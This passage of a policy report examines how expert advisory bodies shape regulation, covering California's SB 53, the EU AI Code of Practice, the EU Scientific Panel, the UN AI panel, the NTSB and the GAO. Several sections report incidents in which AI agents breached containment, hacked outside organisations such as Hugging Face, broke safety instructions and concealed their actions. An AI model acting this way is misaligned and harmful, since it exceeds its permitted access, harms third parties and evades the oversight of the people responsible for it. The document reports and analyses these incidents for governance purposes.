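A chapter of the final report summarises this feedback, including requests for clarification, criticisms and topics the group considered out of scope, and lists the main changes to each section. For example, the group put more emphasis on a narrow definition of incidents, added a mention of whistleblower protection for people who aren't employees, and strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on computing power. The group also said it disagreed with many of the criticisms.

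This is more than most advisory bodies publish, but outsiders still can't connect a particular comment with a particular change. The group didn't say who made each comment, in line with the privacy terms of its form, and it didn't answer criticisms one by one. It attributed the revisions jointly to further review, feedback and the rapid pace of change in AI. Some respondents defended computing thresholds, while others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly. The group's revision matched the second view, but the group may already have been moving toward it.

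### Who deserves the credit?

Politicians described the link between report and law in stronger terms than the experts did. Senator Wiener's office, in *What They Are Saying*, said SB 53 "enacts recommendations" of the working group, while acknowledging that the group had endorsed no specific legislation. Governor Newsom's office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), called the law "responsive to the recommendations". In the same press release, the group's three leaders said only that it "moves us towards" their principles. As the bill shrank, the Assembly committee went from writing in July that it incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" of the group to writing in September that it incorporated "some".

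Both politicians had reasons to emphasise the report. Wiener needed a signature from a governor who had rejected his last bill, and Newsom would find it awkward to refuse a bill based on his own experts' work. Newsom had to explain why he was signing a law on the subject a year after a veto. These motives fit both the substantiating and the legitimising uses of expertise that Boswell describes. But if the report gave Newsom the political cover he needed to sign, it still changed the outcome.

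Industry negotiation explains the final text at least as well as the report does. Opponents of the bill obtained most of the September changes. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that its requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other leading developers already followed. A law that mostly requires large companies to continue what they are doing would have been fairly easy to sign even without a report.

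The report's influence is harder to separate from the governor's preferences because of the usual selection effect: he chose the group's leaders and defined its task. His veto message had already called for safety protocols and evidence-based rules, so he could expect advice along those lines. Wiener also thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation", so Newsom's staff had a direct way to shape the text. Process tracing would need their correspondence with Wiener's office, especially any record from before June 2025 of what the governor would accept.

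On the public evidence, the report probably made it easier for Wiener to restore safety frameworks and incident reporting, and for Newsom to accept them. It very likely supplied the criteria for revising the definitions. Its recommendations weren't enough to secure measures that organised opponents disliked, such as audits.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence act for the 2019 fiscal year to advise on how the United States should develop AI for defence and security. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which all had an interest in government spending on AI.

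The commission drafted legislation, which the California group had avoided doing. Its final report, published in March 2021, included text that members of Congress could copy into a bill, such as the defence act that Congress passes every year. Supplying finished text saves a busy committee's staff a lot of work, which may persuade them to adopt a proposal they only mildly support.

How many of the recommendations became law depends on how a researcher scores partial successes. The commission wanted defence and intelligence leaders to run a joint steering committee on emerging technology. In the defence act for 2021, Congress said that the secretary of defence "may" establish a steering committee on the subject. A lenient researcher would count this as a success, but a strict one would not, because the act did not require the secretary to do anything. The same act created a task force to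 plan a national computing resource for AI researchers. The commission supported this idea, but Stanford's AI institute, which Li co-directs, had also campaigned for it, so a simple count could credit either.

Draft text makes advice easier to trace, but matching wording doesn't show who had the idea first. Leaders of congressional committees, including the armed services committees that write the defence act, appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners. Committee staff could discuss proposals with the commission before it published them, so a matching clause might have started with the committee that adopted it.

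## What have the panels advising on frontier AI changed so far?

The outside experts who drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have had a clearer effect on rules than any other panel on frontier AI. Their text became the main guide for companies that must comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The act's Scientific Panel has helped officials question OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and two international bodies have published assessments of AI risks. Outsiders don't seem able to trace any regulator's decision to the Scientific Panel or either international body.

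### Experts who wrote the rules themselves

The AI Act sets only general duties for developers of the most capable models. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. A company that doesn't sign the code must prove its compliance another way, which takes much more effort, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025).

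The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups, and they wrote the code together. They received nearly 430 submissions before publishing a first draft in November 2024. About 1,000 stakeholders could comment on that draft and on the next two, which followed in December and March. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025.

The chairs who wrote the EU AI Act's Code of Practice count as an advisory body because the Commission and the AI Board could have rejected their text. But most advisers submit a report to officials, who then write the rules. Because the chairs wrote the rules themselves, the agreement rate between advice and outcome would be close to 100% and wouldn't measure their influence. Their influence should be measured by comparing the code with the rules the Commission would have written alone. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of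 Practice at a Crucial Phase* explains that the act allowed the Commission to write its own rules if the code wasn't ready by August 2025, but the Commission never had to do so.

The drafts do show what changed after companies, campaigners and governments had commented. Two of the most disputed commitments went in different directions.

| Version | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Outside assessment before release |
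|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | On the list of risks every signatory must treat as systemic | Signatories "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing" |
| December 2024 | Still on the list, but not for intentional misuse | Only in residual cases |
| March 2025 | Moved to a list of risks "for potential consideration" | Harder for companies to exempt themselves |
| July 2025 | Not among the specified risks, though companies must consider risks to fundamental rights | Required, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified assessor |

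### How discrimination left the list

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, mass manipulation and "large-scale illegal discrimination".

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, wanted a broader definition of discrimination. CDT (2024) objected that discrimination against small minorities might get lower priority because of the qualifier "large-scale", and that nobody yet knew how anti-discrimination law applied to these models. The chairs kept the qualifiers on both scale and legality in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They also created a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy violations and surveillance.

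Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical words, for discrimination to be listed as an optional risk, according to confidential papers described in *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl. The chairs made this change in March.

The chairs made the change after the request, which is consistent with influence. In a policy brief, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) write that discrimination had already become optional in the December draft, before the companies complained about that draft. But the December draft still listed discrimination among the risks that signatories had to treat as systemic.

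The companies' identical wording shows that they coordinated, but not that they persuaded the chairs. They had sent the papers to national governments, and the chairs may have had a legal reason for the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, but it also names fundamental rights among the things such a risk can harm, so both sides could cite the definition. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the act's preamble explicitly mentions discrimination. It attributes the change to a narrow reading, under which a risk counts only if a model's most advanced capabilities cause it. That reading makes discrimination easy to exclude, because much weaker systems can discriminate too.

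The AI Office was already reconsidering the list in December. It added a note to that month's draft explaining that "systemic risk" had to mean the same thing for every company, and that the list might belong in its own guidelines. Only the chairs' and officials' correspondence between December and March could show whether the lobbying, the legal argument or both led to the change.

The March version led members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act, including Brando Benifei, one of its lead negotiators, to tell the Commission of their "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The final code no longer has a separate optional list. Companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes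 that these rights are missing from the list of specified risks. The paper also describes it as uncertain whether companies and the AI Office will take discrimination into account in practice. The final code may meet the critics' demands somewhat better than the March version did, but it meets them much less than the November draft did.

### How outside assessment survived

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them choose between internal and external testing. In November the chairs went further by proposing independent testing before release. Industry representatives objected that this was burdensome, unfeasible and beyond the scope of the act. In December, according to CSIS, the chairs limited outside assessment to residual cases and added that it was not pre-approval. In March they strengthened the requirement for outside assessment again, and the Ada Lovelace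 Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to excuse themselves.

A later industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, also argued for weakening the commitment, so that the code would only encourage outside assessment. The chairs kept the requirement, with the two exceptions shown in the table.

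These exceptions closely resemble the industry paper, which suggested encouraging outside assessment when a model posed additional risks compared with existing ones and the developer could find qualified assessors. But the chairs had already raised both ideas in November. They wrote then that developers could do less when a new model had the same capabilities as models already safely in use, and they asked how the code could allow for the immaturity of the assessment industry. Someone who compared only the paper and the final code might therefore credit industry with both exceptions.

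The requirement for outside assessment is the best evidence that the expert chairs made a difference. The act did not demand it, but the chairs proposed it in their first draft and it survived repeated objections from companies. In California, experts also recommended third-party assessment, but legislators removed the audits within two months. The chairs had the advantage of writing the text themselves. They also had allies, including organisations worried about catastrophic risks and, according to CSIS, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the AI Office might have included some version of the requirement without the chairs.

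The requirement applies only to companies that sign. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), many developers had signed, but Meta and Chinese AI companies had not.

The same industry paper had more success opposing "adequacy assessments". The March draft would have required a company to send the AI Office forecasts of a model's capabilities and risks, and its plans for managing them, within four weeks of notifying the office about the model. The paper argued that these assessments would often be due before training had finished and would therefore be misleading. The final code contains no such duty. The paper also recommended dropping harmful manipulation from the main list of risks, but the chairs kept it. Whistleblower protection was in the November draft but had been removed by July.

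### Whose input shows?

Nobody seems to have compared all the submissions with all the drafts, so the evidence comes from campaigners, policy researchers and participants. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code. It cites the article by Nemitz and Oueslati, so it is not fully independent support for their view. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, reported in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that the final code reflected most of its recommendations. This agreement doesn't show that its recommendations changed the code, because other participants may have asked for the same things.

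Access to the chairs was unequal. Corporate Europe Observatory found that model developers attended dedicated workshops with them, and that 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. Most other participants submitted written questions and voted on which ones the AI Office should answer. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the March draft, and one participant said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

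The Commission denied favouring anyone, and its spokesperson told Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that all participants could engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which offered dedicated workshops to model developers and said the chairs planned to invite civil society to additional ones.

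Google complained, by contrast, that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. CSIS estimated that industry made up roughly 20% of participants, so Google was right about the numbers. Civil society and independent experts seem to have dominated the process judging by the number of participants, and companies judging by the number of workshops, but neither count shows who changed the text.

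The chairs added boxes that explained their changes. In one box in the December draft, they wrote that they had set out the considerations behind their list of risks and left companies flexibility to identify others, but they didn't say whose comments led to the new optional category. Elsewhere in the draft, they described their sources only as a wide range of stakeholders, including companies and civil society. An outsider can therefore trace a commitment from one version to the next, but can seldom trace it back to a particular comment.

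Less information is available about the final months. Experts in the working groups told Torchio and Goodgeri that the Commission became much less transparent around the time of the March draft. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, who works at an AI governance non-profit, wrote in June 2025 that officials had given a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest text. The chairs removed the adequacy assessments and whistleblower protection in this period, so these removals are among the hardest changes to explain.

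Companies could also influence the code without persuading anyone that a clause was wrong, because they could refuse to sign it. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, five months before the text was final. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU treated signatures as the measure of success, which gave companies leverage. But CSIS warned the chairs that a code made against industry's wishes would have no legitimacy. If the chairs weakened a clause because they expected companies to walk away, the reason would not appear in any submission.

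### The Scientific Panel's first six months

The Commission appointed the AI Act's 60-member Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026. Four of its members, Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald, were among the 13 people who drafted the code. The Commission gains advisers who know what the commitments were meant to achieve. But if the panel later advises the AI Office to interpret the code strictly, that advice will count less as independent support because it will come partly from the code's drafters.

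On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Members discussed losses of control in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations. They also discussed whether people can still monitor advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

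The panel has since contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from both companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices.

This is good evidence that officials used the panel, but weak evidence that it changed what they did. The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) passes on a report that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That question may have come from the panel, which had discussed the subject on 9 October. But the concern was already public, and officials may have put it on the meeting's agenda because they planned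 to ask about it.

The panel probably didn't cause the inquiry either. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published five days after the special meeting, reported that the EU was already investigating both companies. The AI Office would almost certainly have sent some questions without the panel. To measure what the panel added, a researcher would need the office's own list of questions from before the meeting, which would serve the same purpose as the sealed record in the example of the 100 decisions.

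A good technical question can still matter a great deal. A company required to list every breach of containment, for example, may reveal a pattern it would not have mentioned if asked only about the incidents in the news. If the AI Office later acts on such an answer, the panel's question could contribute more than a long report. Whether any of its questions had that effect will depend on the companies' replies, which the Commission may keep confidential.

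The panel doesn't appear to have issued any formal alerts or opinions, as the Commission's accounts of its work up to 25 November mention none. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a systemic risk, and the Commission can use one as grounds for placing a model under the act's strictest rules. Members sign a confidentiality declaration, so the panel could have issued an alert that isn't public yet.

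The absence of an alert isn't a sign that the panel has failed. An alert about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents would have given the AI Office little new information, since it was already questioning both companies. The panel was also still defining its first projects, on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, at its second regular meeting on 23 November. There, the AI Office described the priorities on which it wanted scientific input and invited members to suggest other topics. If the panel works only on the office's priorities, the same selection effect will arise as with the FDA's committees.

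### The Advisory Forum

The AI Act's 174-member Advisory Forum is at an even earlier stage. On 16 November it adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one for its commercial members and one for the others, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The AI Office proposed subjects it might want advice on, and members discussed AI companions and AI agents in small groups. The Commission reported no formal opinion from the forum.

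The non-commercial co-chair, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, works for CDT's European branch, which criticised the March draft of the code. If the forum later makes a recommendation on discrimination, a researcher who started counting in 2026 could credit the forum with an idea that CDT had been promoting since 2024.

### The UN panel's brief on loss of control

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel produces yearly reports and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. Its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

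The UN panel's first brief, on 21 September 2026, covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that three conditions for losing control had come together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel was less worried by OpenAI's apparent lapse in basic cybersecurity than by another explanation, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

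No regulatory decision seems to cite the brief. The EU's Scientific Panel met to discuss the same subject 18 days after the brief, and Bengio is a member of both panels, so the brief's ideas could easily have reached the EU. But the hacking incidents prompted both the brief and the meeting. Officials would have had to discuss agents that attack outside organisations even if the UN panel had published nothing.

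The panel doesn't recommend policies, so nobody can calculate an agreement rate for it. Its influence would have to come through what Weiss called enlightenment, for example by leading a regulator to ask how a company trains its agents as well as how it secures its computers. The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, as the Commission has described them, focus on containment and safety practices. These are closer to the cybersecurity lesson than to the panel's deeper concern, although the full requests may go further.

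### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* presents the same difficulty. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including a panel of advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report endorses no policy and makes no specific recommendations. It is meant to give governments a shared account of what AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them.

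At least one draft rule refers to the report. In December 2024, the chairs of the EU code explained how they had selected systemic risks. One consideration was whether major international documents recognised the risk, and their examples included the report's interim version and an interim report by an earlier UN advisory body on AI.

The citation doesn't establish influence. The chairs had published their list a month before they explained the criteria, so the explanation could be their actual reasoning or a later justification. Bengio also chaired the report and one of the code's working groups, so the drafters were partly citing a colleague's work. He and the other chairs could have proposed the same risks without the report.

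The report's coverage of a risk seems to have counted for little when the risk was contested, as discrimination was. The first full edition, published in January 2025, covered bias, but two months later the chairs removed discrimination from the mandatory list. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves bias out, so it would no longer support putting discrimination back on the list.

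Bengio's roles also make it hard to tell the panels' influence apart. He helped draft the code, is a member of the EU's Scientific Panel, co-chairs the UN's panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Other experts' roles overlap too. If these bodies agree that loss of control deserves more attention, a regulator may think it has four independent opinions even though some of the same people are behind them. Bengio's personal conversations with officials may matter more than any of the documents, but a citation search would miss those conversations.

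### A statement too recent to judge

On 16 November 2026, two more of the Commission's advisory bodies, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, published a joint statement on AI. According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they called for full enforcement of the AI Act, stronger testing of highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses of AI, and a European capacity to evaluate AI systems without depending on the companies that develop them.

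It is too early to look for effects, and the influence of some of the advice will be hard to measure later. The Commission was already enforcing the act, so continued enforcement would be weak evidence of influence. The call for independent evaluation capacity would be a better test if someone records now what the Commission plans to spend on it.

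## Which design features make advice traceable, and which make it followed?

Outsiders struggle to trace what the panels on frontier AI have changed, partly because of how governments designed them. Most of the panels issue no numbered recommendations, and officials rarely have to answer them in writing. Some advisory bodies in other fields number their recommendations and must receive written responses, and anyone can follow their advice for years.

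Making advice traceable may not increase its uptake, meaning the share that an authority adopts for any reason. The evidence on traceability is fairly good because readers can check directly whether advice can be traced. The evidence on uptake is much weaker because it mostly comes from comparing bodies that differ in many ways at once.

### The form of the advice

When a regulator asks its advisers a specific question, outsiders can compare the answer with the decision. Researchers have made this comparison for hundreds of FDA votes but not for the Commission's expert groups, which is strong evidence that specific questions make advice traceable. The only evidence on whether they also get advice followed is Weiss's observation that research directly affects mostly narrow, low-level decisions. Whoever writes the question can also limit the answer. The FDA, for example, never asked its advisers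 to vote on the evidence it later used to approve Aduhelm.

A recorded vote shows what position a committee took, when it took it, and how divided its members were. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found that the FDA disagreed more often with divided committees. The agency may hesitate to overrule a united panel, or the applications that divide a committee may also be hard for the agency to judge. Nobody seems to have tested whether the FDA follows a committee's advice less closely when the committee holds a discussion without voting.

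Numbering a report's recommendations lets people track each one separately. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives each of its recommendations a code. When the House of Representatives passed an aviation safety bill in 2026, the NTSB used the codes to compare the bill with its advice. It concluded that the bill didn't require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft, in any of the five kinds of airspace where the NTSB wanted it.

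Numbering makes recommendations traceable only if each item asks for one thing. The High-Level Expert Group on AI numbered its recommendations, yet observers disagree whether it made 33 or more than 100. There is no evidence that numbering makes an authority more likely to adopt a recommendation.

Draft legal text seems most likely to raise both uptake and traceability, because it saves officials work and makes every later change visible. The EU's code of practice, which the expert chairs drafted, kept outside assessment, but California's law did not. However, the chairs had the Commission's authority to write the code, so their success doesn't show that offering a draft would help an adviser without that authority.

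### The duty to answer the National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its advice. It sends many of its recommendations to the Department of Transportation, whose agencies regulate aviation, railways, cars and pipelines.

Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the transportation secretary must answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The secretary must give a timetable for whatever the department will adopt and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. In 2024, Congress required the NTSB to publish every recommendation and reply in a free online database. For recommendations on airline operations, the secretary also reports to Congress each year on unfinished work, refusals and missed deadlines. The Coast Guard must also respond to recommendations within 90 days, according to Counsel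 Stack's *Responses to safety recommendations*.

The Department of Transportation (2026) updated its internal procedures on 28 July, for the first time since 1994. Its agencies must now answer urgent recommendations within 30 days and meet the NTSB at least quarterly. They must also tell the department's leadership about any impasse, including one over the cost of regulation.

The wording of the new order could make refusals harder to count. The statute lets the department "refuse", while the order directs agencies to "identify barriers that prevent adopting the recommendation". A researcher could read a reply that identifies barriers as a refusal, or as a sign that the agency will act once the barriers are gone.

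NTSB staff then assess the reply and propose a grade, which the Board's members approve. They can close a recommendation as acceptable or unacceptable, or keep it open and record the response so far as unacceptable. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* says the agency monitors each recommendation until it is closed, which usually takes several years. To remove outdated recommendations, the chair must review open ones at least every five years and decide whether to update, close or reissue them, according to LegalFix's *Reports, studies, and retrospective reviews*.

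The NTSB has issued more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82% of them as acceptable, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. On 30 September 2025, 1,143 were still open. The figures for individual regulators in its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* are less favorable.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Open with an unacceptable response at the end of 2025 |
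|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| All transport agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

Of the 43 recommendations to these agencies that the NTSB closed in 2025, it judged the agency's response acceptable in 36 (84%), close to the lifetime figure. By that measure, the highway and railroad regulators score 100%, but together they had 100 open recommendations for which the NTSB considered their response unacceptable. Because the rate counts only closed recommendations, an agency can score well by neither adopting advice nor refusing it. A journalism centre counted action by the railroad regulator on only five of 81 recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations*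 (2026).

The grades also reflect the NTSB's opinion of how much action is enough. An agency that has reduced a risk in a different way may consider the matter settled while the NTSB keeps it open. Outsiders can read the published replies and judge whose argument is stronger.

The duty to reply doesn't cover Congress, which mattered after a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB made urgent recommendations that March and says the secretary acted on them immediately. Its final report in January 2026 made 50 more. Six months later, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that many of the safety gaps were no closer to a solution. The Senate and the House had passed different bills, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to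 Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*.

### How the Government Accountability Office tracks its recommendations

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. It made 1,833 new recommendations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, and GAO reported 1,173 for the following year. It lists open recommendations in a public database and generally checks progress with each agency at least once a year. It also writes to agency heads about the open recommendations it considers most important, and sent 31 such letters in fiscal 2025.

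GAO's main measure is the share of recommendations that agencies have implemented after a fixed period. The rate was 77% in fiscal 2025, up from 70% the year before but below the 80% target. GAO also lengthened the period from four years to five, explaining that government problems had become more complex and took longer to fix. Both figures appear to describe the recommendations it made in fiscal 2020. If so, the increase reflects what agencies did with an extra year and doesn't show whether they became more responsive.

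Rates also vary widely around the average. The Department of Veterans Affairs had implemented 88%, according to TechTarget, and the Department of Defense 67%, according to Legis1. Progress is much slower on GAO's priority recommendations, the subject of its letters.

| Department | Priority recommendations in 2025 | Implemented by summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | 79 | 17 |
| Homeland Security | 39 | 5 |
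| Office of Personnel Management | 14 | 3 |

These come to 25 of 132, or 19%, in about a year. The 19% can't be compared directly with the 77%, because GAO chooses priorities from recommendations that agencies haven't yet implemented. The length of the list doesn't measure progress either. The Defense Department's list shrank from 79 to 53, but GAO had removed the priority label from 16 recommendations and added seven new ones.

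GAO also makes recommendations to Congress. According to its *Recommendations for Congress*, 277 were open in February 2026, and bills already introduced would have at least partly addressed 103 of them. FEDmanager's *GAO* reports that nearly a quarter of the more than 1,150 recommendations GAO has made to Congress since 2000 remained unresolved in April.

Unlike most advisory bodies, GAO also tries to show that its advice caused the change. Before it claims a benefit, its staff must document that GAO's work led to it and check that the agency or Congress has substantially completed the action. They usually take the savings estimate from an outside source, such as the agency or Congress's budget office. GAO claimed $62.7 billion in benefits for fiscal 2025. The largest example it gives is $16.6 billion that the Small Business Administration saved by rejecting ineligible or fraudulent applications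 for Covid-19 loans, after GAO recommended better oversight.

This is a form of process tracing that the adviser does itself. GAO's description of the rule doesn't mention estimating what the agency would have done without its advice. The Small Business Administration might have tightened its checks anyway as evidence of fraud accumulated, in which case GAO's share of the $16.6 billion would be smaller.

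### What a reply, a deadline and a tracker add

The duty to respond makes the authority give reasons, the deadline makes a missing answer noticeable, and the tracker shows what the authority did after it replied. The NTSB's records are strong evidence that these three features together make advice traceable. GAO's database makes its recommendations traceable in much the same way.

It is harder to show that these features make advice more likely to be followed. Congress imposed the duty to answer the NTSB in the same legislation that separated it from the Department of Transportation, so comparing recommendations before and after that legislation couldn't isolate the effect of the duty. Love's study of public comments suggests that a duty to respond can also produce a good explanation of a decision that officials had already made.

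Both bodies are also watchdogs, so their uptake figures are a poor guide to how often agencies follow ordinary advisers. GAO reports to Congress, which controls agencies' budgets. After GAO analysed delays in building a new class of Navy frigate, Congress gave the programme about $1 billion less than the Navy requested, the cost of one ship. The NTSB can assess how well other agencies protect the public, and it hears appeals against FAA enforcement. Agencies can reject either body's recommendations, but they have more reason to cooperate than they would with a panel of part-time scientists that used the same tracker.

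### When and how the advisers work

Advice that arrives before officials have settled their position is more likely to change it, as Metz expected of the Commission's expert groups. The urgent recommendations after the Washington collision fit this idea, but they also arrived when the department was under intense public pressure, and they needed no new law. An effect on uptake is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Early advice is also harder to trace, because there is usually no published draft to compare with the final rule.

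An authority finds it harder to avoid unwelcome advice when an advisory body can raise issues unasked. The NTSB can make recommendations from any investigation, whether or not the regulator wants them, and British select committees have the same freedom. Such freedom may lower uptake but increase influence, though no study seems to have tested this directly.

Congress requested or required 96% of GAO's work in fiscal 2025, so GAO chooses few of its own questions. But the agencies under review don't choose the questions either, which removes the selection effect that matters most for measuring GAO's influence on them.

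Access to confidential data can make advice more useful but harder to trace. GAO credits its assessment of a classified weapons programme with about $4 billion in savings, but the public can trace almost none of the assessment's influence because GAO presented its findings to congressional committees in closed oral briefings. The EU's Scientific Panel on AI may face the same problem because its members sign confidentiality declarations.

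An advisory body with an independent secretariat has its own staff to write its papers. If a paragraph from an NTSB report appears in a regulation, the regulator's officials are unlikely to have drafted both, whereas Commission officials might have drafted both a regulation and an expert group's report. Shared wording is therefore better evidence of a connection when the secretariat is independent. Whether independence makes regulators more likely to follow the advice is unknown, and officials may find an outside team's proposals less practical than their own. Independence also costs money. The NTSB had 416 employees at the end of fiscal 2025, and GAO had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff.

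Published dissent shows which options the advisers considered and which arguments the majority rejected. It also gives the authority a reason to ignore the advice. The FDA departs more often from the advice of divided committees, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Where advice needs consensus to carry its full weight, as governments' advice to ICANN does, members have reason to settle their differences privately, and a researcher who sees only unanimous reports can't tell how much the members conceded.

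### Comparisons between advisory systems

More than 75,000 outside experts sit on over 1,000 advisory committees across the US executive branch, according to *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020). The law requires the committees to be fairly balanced in the views they represent. Feinstein and Hemel found that little was known about whether the committees met this requirement, when agencies used them, or how they influenced decisions.

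According to The Regulatory Review, Feinstein and Hemel's main argument is that advisory committees give a new administration a "shallow state" that can counterbalance career officials, because committee membership changes with election results while career officials stay for years. They see this as a way to make agencies more responsive to voters, and think the committees may also improve policy by gathering information.

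Advisers' influence is harder to measure when the same president appoints both them and the agency's head. Suppose a new president appoints the head and most of the advisers, and the head sides with the advisers against the career staff. The shift rate would be high, but the head might have overruled the staff without any advice. To tell whether the advice made a difference, a researcher would need to record the views of the agency's leadership as well as those of its staff.

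Other countries require governments by law to reply to advice. Britain's Climate Change Act requires the government to respond to the Climate Change Committee's progress report every year, and to publish its reasons if it sets an emissions budget at a different level than the committee advised. Dutch ministers have three months to give parliament their position on an advisory council's report. In Norway and Sweden, temporary commissions prepare many reforms and include their members' dissents in their published reports, which the government then sends out for comment.

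These rules make the advice easier to trace, but comparing countries won't easily show whether the rules lead governments to follow more of it. A government that binds itself to answer a climate council is probably keener than most to cut emissions, so it would tend to adopt more of the council's advice even if the duty had no effect. Comparing one country before and after it introduced such a duty would help, if no new government took office at the same time.

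### What traceability may cost

Advisers who expect their successes to be counted may ask for less. Modest requests succeeded more often in both Shapiro's study of American rules and Russell and Benton's study of select committees. The NTSB counts one success when a regulator issues a requested advisory bulletin that only encourages pipeline companies to adopt a safety system, the same as it would for a mandatory system. GAO's 80% target gives its staff a similar reason to prefer recommendations that agencies will accept.

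There is some evidence that GAO and the NTSB don't favor easy recommendations. GAO missed its 80% target every year from 2020 to 2025, which would be odd if it were choosing easy recommendations to reach it. The 197 unacceptable responses suggest that the NTSB keeps asking for things regulators don't want to do. But both bodies have secure legal mandates, and a new panel hoping for renewal might be more cautious. Grading recommendations by size, as Russell and Benton did, would reduce the temptation to choose easy ones. GAO's targets for financial benefits also reward staff for recommendations worth a lot of money.

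Good advice is also realistic, since a proposal that no regulator could carry out would help nobody. NTSB staff aim for recommendations that are "actionable, effective, and measurable". But advisers may quietly drop an idea because officials dislike it. Publishing dissents and a short list of rejected options would reveal some of these cases.

Publicity may also make advisers less candid. The Commission used this argument to defend closed meetings of expert groups, and participants in the Internet Governance Forum valued being able to speak without making commitments. To make advice traceable, the authority mainly needs to publish the final advice and its own reply, so members can still deliberate in private.

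The most serious drawback of making advice traceable is that agencies may stop asking for it. The FDA has sharply cut referrals to its committees, which is a warning sign, although it may not have done so to avoid disagreement. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires most outside committees to meet openly and keep records. Bull (2011) described compliance with the act as a major consideration for agencies that want outside advice, and Morrison (2015), in *Science in the Modern Administrative State*, counts the act among many constraints on the use of outside scientific reviewers. Each requirement makes advice easier to trace but gives officials another reason to consult an expert informally instead.

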